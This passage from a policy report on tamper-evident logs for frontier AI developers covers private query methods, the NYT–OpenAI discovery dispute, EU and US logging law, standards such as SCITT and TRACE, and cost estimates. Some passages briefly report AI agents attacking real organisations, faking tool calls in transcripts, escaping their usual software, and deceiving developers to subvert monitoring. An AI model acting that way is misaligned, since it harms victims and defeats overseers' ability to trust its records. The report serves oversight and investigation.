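With a sorted index, a developer can prove that no indexed command exactly matches the one an investigator asks about. The index uses a verifiable random function, a keyed hash whose owner can prove that a result is correct without revealing the key. At the end of each hour, the developer uses this function to compute a tag for every command, sorts the tags, builds a Merkle tree over them and adds the root to its witnessed log. When the investigator asks about a command, the developer computes its tag and proves that the tag is correct. It then uses inclusion proofs to show that two tags,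 one smaller than the requested tag and one larger, are at neighboring positions in the index. Since no tag lies between them, the command isn't in the index. For 36 million tags, the two inclusion proofs take less than 2 KB, and the investigator learns nothing about other commands except two random-looking values.

Extra spaces in the command would produce a different tag, so the developer should also index the parts that an attacker can't easily vary, such as network addresses. The developer could leave an entry out of the index. Investigators can sample log entries and check that their tags are present, but sampling is unlikely to catch a single omission. Using attested software to build the index would be better evidence that the index is complete.

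### Split keys and searchable encryption

A developer can encrypt its log so that nobody can read it alone. In Shamir's secret sharing, it hides the key in a random curve. For a scheme in which any three of five holders can recover the key, the curve is:

f(x) = key + a × x + b × x²

Each holder receives one point on the curve, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Three points determine the curve and therefore the key, while two points are consistent with every possible key. The holders might be the developer, a court, a privacy regulator, an auditor and a civil liberties group. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, uses a similar arrangement in which five of seven people have to cooperate to recover a key that secures domain names.

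Recovering a key takes a fraction of a second, however large the log is. But releasing the key for 14:00 to 15:00 exposes every entry from that hour. A server could decrypt all of them, 360 GB at 10 KB each, in a minute or two. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the log if the developer keeps an unencrypted copy.

Searchable encryption narrows the release to entries that match a search. The developer gives an outside custodian an encrypted copy of the log and an encrypted index of its words. The holder of the search key can issue a token for one search, such as a particular command during a particular hour, and the custodian uses the token to find the matching entries without learning the command. *Dynamic Searchable Encryption in Very-Large Databases* (Cash, Jaeger et al., 2014) describes searching encrypted databases with tens of billions of record-keyword pairs. The search time depends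 mainly on the number of matches, so a search for a rare command can be very fast.

The custodian still sees how many entries match, which ones they are and, in most designs, whether someone repeats a search. These patterns can reveal the query. Suppose the custodian knows that the command being searched for is one of 1,024 candidates. It could open a customer account with the developer and send ten prompts, each containing half of the candidates, chosen so that every candidate appears in a different combination of prompts. When someone searches for the command, the custodian can identify it from which of the ten prompts match. AI developers are unusually exposed to this attack because any customer can write text into their logs.

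### Private set intersection and zero-knowledge answers

The investigator may also want to keep the command secret from the developer. A guilty developer that learns what the victim recorded can fit its story to the evidence. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

1. The investigator scrambles each command from the victim's log with a secret key a and sends the results.
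2. The developer scrambles them again with its own secret key b and returns them. It also sends the commands in its log, scrambled with b.
3. The investigator scrambles the developer's commands with a and looks for values that appear in both lists.

The scrambling is exponentiation in a suitable mathematical group, where the order of the exponents doesn't matter: (H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a. The same command therefore has the same scrambled value in both lists. The investigator learns the matches, and each side learns the size of the other's list.

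*Efficient Batched Oblivious PRF with Applications to Private Set Intersection* (Kolesnikov, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2016) used a faster method to compare two lists of about a million items in 3.8 seconds. *Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-Element Sets* (Kamara, Mohassel and colleagues, 2014) had already handled lists of more than a billion items by adding a helper server. An hour of the example log is well within that range.

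Either side can lie about its list. The developer can leave out the incriminating command, and the investigator can add four billion guesses. To prevent omissions, the developer can commit to its scrambled commands every hour, before it knows of any investigation. Capping the length of the investigator's list limits the guesses.

A zero-knowledge proof can answer more complicated questions, such as whether any command contained the address and came from a particular model. It reveals only the answer and whatever the parties have made public, such as the log's root and the query. Producing the proof can be slow. If checking one entry takes five hashes and the prover handles 500,000 hashes a second, an hour of the log takes about six minutes with a hash function designed for such proofs. SHA-256 is much slower to prove, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, so the same proof would take about ten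 hours. Research systems for proving database queries have mostly worked on tables of a few million rows or fewer, and this log would be considerably larger.

### Queries in an enclave or clean room

None of these methods works well for a vague question, such as whether any agent appeared to be preparing an attack, because someone or something has to read the text to answer it. The investigator could run a search program or an AI model inside a trusted execution environment that holds the log and releases only a short answer. The messaging app Signal already uses such an environment to compare users' address books with its list of registered users. A text search runs there at close to normal speed, and reading with a model costs about as much as it would outside. The answer still reveals something about the log. A developer that owns the machine might also spy on the search or forge the result,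 for the reasons given under "Hardware attestation of the code that ran".

A clean room replaces the enclave with a guarded room and a set of rules. OpenAI set one up in San Francisco for the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers have brought against it. The publishers' lawyers and experts searched OpenAI's training data there on laptops the company provided. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' request for sanctions against OpenAI, alleges that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the publishers only needed to run their searches again. Whoever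 is right, an investigator's work shouldn't depend on a machine run by the company under investigation, so a neutral operator could run the room and keep its own backups.

### Who approves a query

Queries that look harmless on their own can together expose a single account. A service with a billion users has about 2^30 accounts, so 30 yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one. Someone can also ask how many accounts sent the command, and then how many did so excluding one named account. If the second number is lower, the named account sent it. The approver therefore has to see earlier queries as well as the new one.

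A court is the natural approver in a domestic case. For countries A and B, it could be a panel with members from both and a neutral chair. A workable procedure would be:

1. The investigator states the exact command, the time range, the fields to return and the maximum number of results.
2. The approver checks the request against earlier ones and signs it.
3. Before running the query, the system adds a commitment to the signed request to a witnessed log.
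4. Afterward, it logs the number of results and a hash of the answer. If there are more results than the request allowed, it withholds the answer.
5. After an agreed period, the investigator opens the commitment, so that the developer and the public can see what the query was.

The delay in the last step keeps a suspect from learning about the query during the investigation. Logging the commitment first prevents anyone from running a query and later denying it.

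### Bulk access in the New York Times lawsuit

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. There was no trusted way to search the logs, so the dispute became about whether OpenAI should keep and hand over conversations in bulk.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. The general duty to keep new data ended on September 26. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.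 OpenAI also had to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Her November order, Wang (2025), required OpenAI to hand over all 20 million with users' identities removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported that a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

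OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant, which is a strong argument for a narrower method. But OpenAI's proposal would have given the publishers no way to check its search, and they had reason to want one.

The sample OpenAI handed over in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation, made by an AI tool. The court called it "unusable," and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. The publishers say OpenAI also replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and it replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. If OpenAI had committed to each conversation when logging it, the publishers could have checked that the replacements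 were genuine and seen which originals were missing, though they still couldn't have recovered the missing text.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI concealed its ability to search its logs for their content and that it already had a set of 78 million conversations with identities removed. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version of their filing. In March, Wang found that OpenAI's witness had not been properly prepared for his first deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The publishers asked for sanctions in July. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the company was protecting users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI filed its opposition on August 14, according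 to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

The sanctions request still appears to be pending. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reports that the court had not decided the main copyright question by early November either.

Exact-match tags wouldn't have been enough in this case, because ChatGPT may reproduce an article with small changes. An approved search program in a neutral clean room could have looked for conversations with long overlaps with the publishers' articles and released only those. The publishers would still have needed some random conversations to check that the program wasn't missing many matches, but probably far fewer than 20 million.

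### Retention and contracts under which nothing is kept

A commitment is useless once nobody holds the data behind it. In the example, this would happen if the developer deleted the July entries after 30 days and the investigator arrived in September. According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days and keeps business customers' inputs and outputs in its logs for no more than 30 days. The law may require longer retention (see "Legal duties and technical standards for AI logs").

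Retained data can also be hard to use. The publishers say that OpenAI keeps conversations searchable for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them, and that it compressed tens of billions after the lawsuit began. An index built while the data is still searchable would let investigators find the few entries worth decompressing.

The 2025 preservation order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had none of their records to preserve. If an attacker had such a contract, their records would be missing too, and no commitment scheme could recover them.

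The developer could give these customers a signed receipt for each request, with the salts, and keep only the commitments. An innocent customer could then open its own records to clear itself, but a guilty one could claim to have lost its receipts. The contract should therefore require customers to keep receipts for a set period and specify the consequences if they don't.

The developer could also delete the text and keep only the keyed tags from the sorted index. When the victim's log turns up in September, the investigator can still test whether the command was among July's entries. If the tags are stored by account, a match also identifies the account. But the deletion is incomplete, because anyone who can compute tags can check whether a customer sent a particular text. A customer who was promised that nothing would be kept could reasonably object, so the contract has to allow the tags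 explicitly. Limiting them to a few high-risk fields, such as the network addresses that agents contact, would make them easier to accept.

### Erasure by destroying salts and keys

Privacy laws often give people a right to have their data erased, but an append-only log never removes an entry. Reilly proposes keeping personal data out of the log and storing only salted commitments there. To erase a field, the company destroys the value and the salt in every copy it controls, including backups, and then adds an entry recording the erasure. The old commitment stays in place, so the Merkle tree still verifies.

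After erasure, a commitment to a value with few possibilities remains guessable, as Reilly warns, but only if a copy of the salt survives. Once every copy of a random 128-bit salt is gone, even a yes-or-no field is safe from guessing. The more serious limit is that erasure doesn't remove copies the company has already disclosed, such as an account name given to an investigator.

The company can encrypt the text of each account's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the entries must be deleted. Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes that would take weeks to rewrite. With one 32-byte key per account, a billion accounts need only 32 GB of keys. The company has to manage these keys carefully, because anyone with a forgotten copy of a key could still read the deleted entries, and losing a key by accident destroys evidence.

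Whether this legally counts as erasure is uncertain. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether leaving a salted commitment behind is compatible with a duty to erase. A regulator could argue that encrypted text is still personal data as long as someone might have kept the key or might one day break the encryption. Companies can reduce the risk by also deleting the encrypted text wherever they can, and relying on key destruction alone for copies they can't easily reach.

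Erasure is also an obvious way to destroy evidence. The account holder in the example could delete the account on July 12, a day after the attack and before anyone had asked about it. The EU's right to erasure exempts data needed for legal claims, but a company can apply this exemption only if it knows a claim is likely. A fixed delay before destroying keys gives victims time to come forward.

Separate keys would also make a court's preservation order less intrusive. A company could split each key among outside holders and delete its own copy, instead of keeping readable copies of everything its users delete. Neither the company nor the other side could then read the conversations until a court approved a specific search.

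## Legal duties and technical standards for AI logs

A court can order a company to preserve records only once a dispute has begun. Until then, which records survive depends on the company's habits and on what the law requires it to keep. AI law so far requires little logging, and none of the rules described below requires tamper evidence.

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include hiring and policing tools, and AI that controls safety functions in products such as medical devices. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its daily operation. The provider mostly decides which events to record for these purposes. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing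 faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Data-protection law can change this period. Developers often delete transcripts after 30 days, so six months is a clear improvement. But neither article mentions hashes, signatures or any other protection against a company rewriting its own logs.

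None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

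Even if these rules had been in force, they would probably not have covered the 2026 hacking incidents. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include testing a model's hacking skills. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and this exemption may cover the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

Ordinary logs can also miss people's part in an incident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check what. The ambiguous confirmation in Zhao's email example illustrates this confusion.

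### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four for the most advanced models: evaluating them, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The list does not include logging what a model does.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice with more detailed requirements. Signatories keep documentation of each model for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement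 and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and keeps the related documentation for at least five years.

A company can hardly establish the chain of events without transcripts, so the code indirectly encourages companies to keep good logs. But the five-year rule helps only after someone has noticed an incident. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, which it could not have done if it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days.

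The code's security appendix calls for an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and for attested trusted execution environments "as appropriate". Both measures are meant to prevent theft, but the register would also help an investigator work out where a model could have run. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves companies a lot of room to decide they don't need attestation.

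### What the European Commission can inspect

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer of general-purpose models is complying with the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Both powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access can include source code, weights, the model's hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The METR and Redwood team had no comparable access at OpenAI. If the Act covers a model like the one behind the July attack, the Commission could demand to run that model.

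The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's access. Under a similar rule in the code of practice, signatories may not store or analyze outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Both rules prevent a company from learning how outsiders test its models. But they also leave gaps in the developer's records while a model may be doing something dangerous. AISI's agents attacked real people and organizations during an outside evaluation. Evaluators should therefore keep their own tamper-evident logs. The developer should also record when logging stopped, when it resumed and whose signed request it followed. Otherwise a company could falsely attribute a gap in its logs to a confidential test.

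The July amendments give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, more power over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal them during an inspection. It can also order the company to retain any data the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers keep most of their staff and computers elsewhere. For records held outside the EU, it would have to rely on remote inspections and the threat of penalties.

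The Commission has five years to fine a general-purpose model's developer, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. Developers usually keep transcripts for far less time.

These rules require documents sent to the Commission to carry a qualified electronic signature, for which an approved provider has checked the signer's identity. This is the closest they come to tamper evidence, but the signature would not reveal edits made before signing, so the Commission would still need a commitment made at the time of the run. The Act relies instead on fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which deter a company only if it thinks someone might find out.

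### State laws and federal contracts in the US

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

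In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack on Hugging Face met this definition, partly because public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues have since found that some agents faked tool calls in their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. It is still debatable whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Applying a definition like this requires studying the transcripts, and a company that would rather not report has little reason to study them closely.

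The incident reports need to contain little more than the date and a brief summary. California gives developers 15 days to file one, and New York gives them 72 hours. California also lets developers redact the safety documents they have to publish, provided they keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require developers to publish a salted commitment to each unredacted document with the redacted version, but doing so would let the state check later that they had kept the original unchanged.

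The US General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for federal agencies, has proposed a contract clause on AI systems. A clause like this could introduce tamper-evident logs sooner than a new law. But it would bind only companies that want government business, and it would probably not cover their internal tests.

### A legal right of access for investigators

Investigators who have access only by agreement, as at OpenAI, depend on the company's goodwill. A legal right of access would end that dependence, but it could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since each one they found would bring in investigators. Such searches can be voluntary, as was Anthropic's, which uncovered break-ins that victims had missed.

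Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with reporting duties. A company that has to report only if it carries out a risk assessment has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, so Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements. The same approach could work for logs. If the law set a minimum for what developers record and how thoroughly they search it, guaranteed access after serious incidents would probably do more good than harm. A court or regulator should approve each request, and investigators should start with narrow queries like those described in "Disclosing one record without exposing the rest".

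### The Singapore Consensus on auditability

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes guidance on managing the risks of AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. It recommends that an agent's developer log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The deployer should make the log tamper-evident, and whoever coordinates a group of agents should keep their logs coherent. When a developer tests its own agents, one company has all three roles, so dividing the tasks provides no independent check.

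Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. Their claim is too optimistic about tamper evidence. Article 12 doesn't require it, and the Chinese guidance they quote calls for operational logs and a complete audit mechanism but doesn't mention tamper evidence.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so that websites can verify which agent sent them. A victim that kept the signed requests would have evidence of their source that OpenAI could not easily dispute. However, an agent that had escaped its usual software wouldn't sign its requests, so a missing signature doesn't rule out an OpenAI agent as the sender.

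### Technical standards and their status

Technical standards could supply the detail that the laws leave out, but most of them are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, a project on AI system logging, reached the draft stage in 2025. It covers what logging systems should be able to do and how to structure the events they record, which makes it the most relevant project for Article 12. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, NIST asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way, but the paper sets no requirements.

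SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is the work of a group at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. It works as follows:

1. An issuer signs a statement about an item, for instance that a certain hash belongs to a certain version of a model.
2. A transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy and adds it to an append-only log.
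3. The service returns a signed receipt, which proves that the statement is in the log.
4. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check both without contacting the service.

Microsoft's signing ledger works in much the same way, issuing a receipt for each entry. A frontier developer could use SCITT to register each new model, or to register the root of its transcript log once a minute.

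Individuals can also submit drafts to the IETF, but these have no official standing. One is Reilly's proposal for a register of AI governance records, which should be cited only as "work in progress" and expires on February 17, 2027. Each record describes either an AI system, including its purpose, model and level of human oversight, or an event such as an incident or suspension. The register's operator publishes the newest hash at least daily, and immediately after recording an incident. The operator also signs periodic statements of what the register should cover and how the operator looked for missing systems. The draft leaves out logs of individual requests, so the register could show which model a company had declared but not what the model did.

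TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, comes closer to recording an agent's activity. According to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), each hardware-attested record links the software that ran, the policies applied, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026. TRACE uses existing IETF standards for attestation and the SCITT draft for logging.

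Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library in ten weeks. This is weak evidence of adoption, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the named backers.

OPAQUE cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to adopt TRACE, and its chief executive said companies could use TRACE to "prove what [their AI agents] actually did". This claim is too strong, because TRACE records have the same weaknesses as the attestation reports they rely on (see "Hardware attestation of the code that ran").

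### Electronic records in court

In US federal courts, a party offering a record as evidence must meet a low bar: it must show enough for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. An engineer can testify about how the logging system works, or a qualified person can certify the record in writing. Since 2017, the rules have also allowed written certification of copied data, which experts usually support by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side can still dispute the record, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

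If a developer gave an outsider the hash of a transcript before a dispute, it can show that the file hasn't changed since then. But the hash doesn't rule out that an agent faked a tool call during the run or that the developer withheld a second transcript. If the file is signed, a court may also need to know who controlled the key.

Courts also restrict hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Routine business records usually qualify for an exception, and courts have generally held that purely automatic records aren't hearsay because no person made a statement. A model's written reasoning is a harder case, because an authentic transcript can prove that Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but not that it believed this.

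Under EU law, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct time and that nobody has changed the data since. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. A developer's own log wouldn't qualify unless an approved trust-service provider ran it. The opposing party can try to rebut either presumption.

A US federal court can penalize a party for losing a record if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it once litigation was foreseeable. The court can tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavorable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A witnessed log of deletions could help the court judge intent by showing whether a transcript was deleted on the usual 30-day schedule or the day after a victim complained.

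## Costs for a frontier AI developer

No law yet requires developers to keep tamper-evident logs, so adoption depends largely on cost. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, the logs themselves would probably cost less than 0.2% of that. Attested hardware would cost more than everything else combined, except for proving every output, which would cost many times the company's whole computing budget.

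### The example developer

No developer publishes all the figures for such an estimate, so the example below combines Anthropic's spending with Google's traffic. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers.

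A reasonable round number for a large developer is 10^15 tokens a month. Google's APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 1.4 × 10^15 a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's volume had grown 40% in three months, so this estimate will soon be out of date. Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch gave no token volumes, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, wanted regulators to correct that omission.

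| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $40 billion a year | Anthropic's third quarter |
| Serving customers | $12 billion a year | 30% of the total |
| Running models internally (research agents, evaluations, reinforcement learning) | $14 billion a year | Assumed to be half the rest |
| Other training | $14 billion a year | The remainder |
| Customers' tokens | 10^15 a month | Google's APIs |
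| Internal tokens | 10^15 a month | Assumed, since spending is similar |
| Requests | 200 billion a month | Assumed 10,000 tokens each |
| Storage | $20 per terabyte per month | Assumed, close to ordinary cloud prices |
| AI chips | 1.8 million | Assumed rent of $2.50 an hour |
| Data centers | $85 billion to build | Colossus 1's cost per chip |

The weakest assumption is how internal spending is split. It has little effect on the estimated cost of storage but a large effect on the estimated cost of attestation.

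### Storing the text

At four bytes per token, the customers' 10^15 tokens a month take up 4 petabytes, or 48 petabytes a year. Keeping the most recent year of text would cost about $11.5 million a year. The disks alone would cost less than €1 million at the price Cankaya and colleagues used for their tapped data center, but the developer would also need servers, electricity and spares.

Larger companies could afford this too. Alphabet said in mid-2026 that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. Storing a year of that text would cost about $37 million a year. The company's capital spending in the third quarter alone was $51.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Even very heavy users' text takes up little storage. OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month, according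 to Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*. A year of that text would fit on one hard disk.

What the developer chooses to keep matters much more than the number of customers:

| Change to the customers' log | Petabytes a month | Cost of keeping a year |
|---|---|---|
| All text, as processed | 4 | $11.5 million |
| Repeated text stored only once | 0.4 in total | $1.2 million |
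| Written reasoning, if not already counted | 1.2 more | $3.5 million more |
| Images, at 1% of tokens | 6.7 more | $19 million more |
| Short fingerprints of activations | 8 more | $23 million more |
| All activations | 3.3 million more | $9.4 trillion more |

Much of an agent's traffic is repeated text because the agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 tokens in each of 100 steps. The model receives 10.9 million tokens over the run, but only about 210,000 of them are new. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* similarly argues that token totals mostly measure computing effort rather than use. A log can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash afterward. The table assumes that 90% of tokens are repeats, which is a low estimate for long agent runs.

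An image may take up a megabyte but count as only 1,500 tokens, which is about 700 bytes per token, compared with four for text. Logs of agents that work through screenshots would therefore take up far more storage than logs of agents that work through text.

Logging the model's written reasoning adds little storage, and token totals probably include it already. If they don't, storage rises by 30%, assuming that the model writes three tokens of reasoning for each token of visible output and that visible output is a tenth of the traffic.

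Saving all activations would take too much storage to be feasible. A model with 100 layers and 16,384 two-byte values per layer produces about 3.3 megabytes of activations per token. Fingerprints like TOPLOC's take about eight bytes per token.

### Hashing, signatures and checkpoints

The cryptography costs almost nothing by comparison. The developer has to hash 8 petabytes of text a month, including internal runs. One processor core can hash about a gigabyte a second, so three cores could keep up on average. Creating the log entries would take about two more at the speeds measured for *Agent Flight Recorder*. Five cores cost perhaps $2,000 a year. Even a hundred times that capacity, to handle busy periods and failures, would cost about $200,000 a year.

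At 512 bytes each, the entries would add 1.2 petabytes a year, which would cost $300,000 to store. Checkpoints published every minute, each with one post-quantum signature from the developer and seven from witnesses, would add up to about 10 gigabytes a year. If each witness cost as much as the certificate log that Geomys runs, seven would cost $70,000. An inclusion proof for one of the year's 2.4 trillion requests would be about 1.3 KB. The total cost is around $600,000 a year.

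The whole log, including internal runs, costs about $3 million a year in the low case, which stores repeated text once and leaves out images. The middle case keeps all text and images and costs $62 million. The high case adds extra reasoning, fingerprints and a second independent copy, and costs $230 million.

### Attestation, taps and recomputation

Attestation costs more because it slows down the most expensive equipment. A 1% slowdown on customers' requests would cost $120 million a year. If the developer also protects its internal runs and the slowdown is 3%, the cost would be $780 million. Adding training, with a 13% slowdown, would bring it to $2.6 billion. Asad and Grunseid measured these slowdowns on Nvidia chips, but Anthropic also has contracts for Google's TPUs, where the slowdowns may differ.

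The cost could be higher when chips are scarce. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Its third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its long-term contract prices. A developer that unexpectedly lost 3% of its capacity would have to replace it at short-term prices or do less work.

Parts for edge taps at all the example's data centers would cost about $8.5 million, or $1.7 million a year over five years. Guarding the taps would cost far more, at $27 million a year if the developer had nine sites, each with 20 guards and inspectors paid $150,000. That would bring the annual total to about $29 million. The high case adds taps inside the data centers, at 1.5% of construction cost, and storage for the 200-byte wrappers around separately sent tokens, for a total of $340 million.

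The developer could afford to recompute more than investigators need. If checking a run costs a third as much as the original computation, checking 0.01% of internal and customer traffic would cost $0.9 million a year, 0.1% would cost $9 million and 1% would cost $87 million. Checking 0.01% would already cover 20 million requests a month, which would almost certainly catch a developer that falsified one record in a million, provided each check worked and investigators could deal with the false alarms. So there is little reason to pay for 1%. Checkers should also pick whole agent runs instead of single requests, so they can read an agent's history once and check all 100 steps.

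### Proving everything or only disputed records

Zero-knowledge proofs for all output would cost between $1 trillion and $2.5 trillion a year, because each proof costs 40 to 95 times as much as the run it verifies. Proofs would have to become at least 2,600 times cheaper to cost no more than 1% of the example developer's compute budget.

Proving only disputed records is affordable. Proofs for ten transcripts of a million tokens each would cost about $5,000 with a 32-billion-parameter model. If proofs for a frontier model cost 20 times as much, they would come to about $100,000 for the ten transcripts, or $14 million for 1,300 transcripts like those from the July attack. But the developer would have had to serve the whole-number version of its model from the start, and that preparation may cost more than the proofs.

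### The whole estimate

The table includes two staff costs. The engineering estimate is based on 20, 60 or 200 people at $1 million a year each, including stock. The investigation estimate is based on one, five or 25 investigations a year at $2 million each. Percentages are shares of compute spending.

| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and storage | $3 million (0.007%) | $62 million (0.15%) | $230 million (0.6%) |
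| Attested hardware | $120 million (0.3%) | $780 million (2%) | $2.6 billion (6.5%) |
| Network taps | $2 million (0.004%) | $29 million (0.07%) | $340 million (0.9%) |
| Recomputing 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% | $0.9 million (0.002%) | $9 million (0.02%) | $87 million (0.2%) |
| Proofs for disputed records | $5,000 (under 0.0001%) | $100,000 (0.0003%) | $14 million (0.04%) |
| Engineering | $20 million (0.05%) | $60 million (0.15%) | $200 million (0.5%) |
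| Investigations | $2 million (0.005%) | $10 million (0.03%) | $50 million (0.1%) |
| **Total** | **$150 million (0.4%)** | **$950 million (2.4%)** | **$3.5 billion (8.8%)** |
| Proofs for all output (not in total) | $1 trillion (26 times) | $1.8 trillion (44 times) | $2.5 trillion (62 times) |

Cankaya expects verification to be politically and commercially acceptable if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware. This is a rough standard here, because the three totals are measured against yearly compute spending. All three are below 10%, and without attestation the middle total falls to $170 million, or about 0.4%.

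### Engineering and delays to research

Logging is easiest where all traffic goes through one system, as most customer requests do. Internal research is harder to log, and Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts. Each research system may have its own format and its own way of starting agents, and new systems appear constantly, so the engineering work is ongoing.

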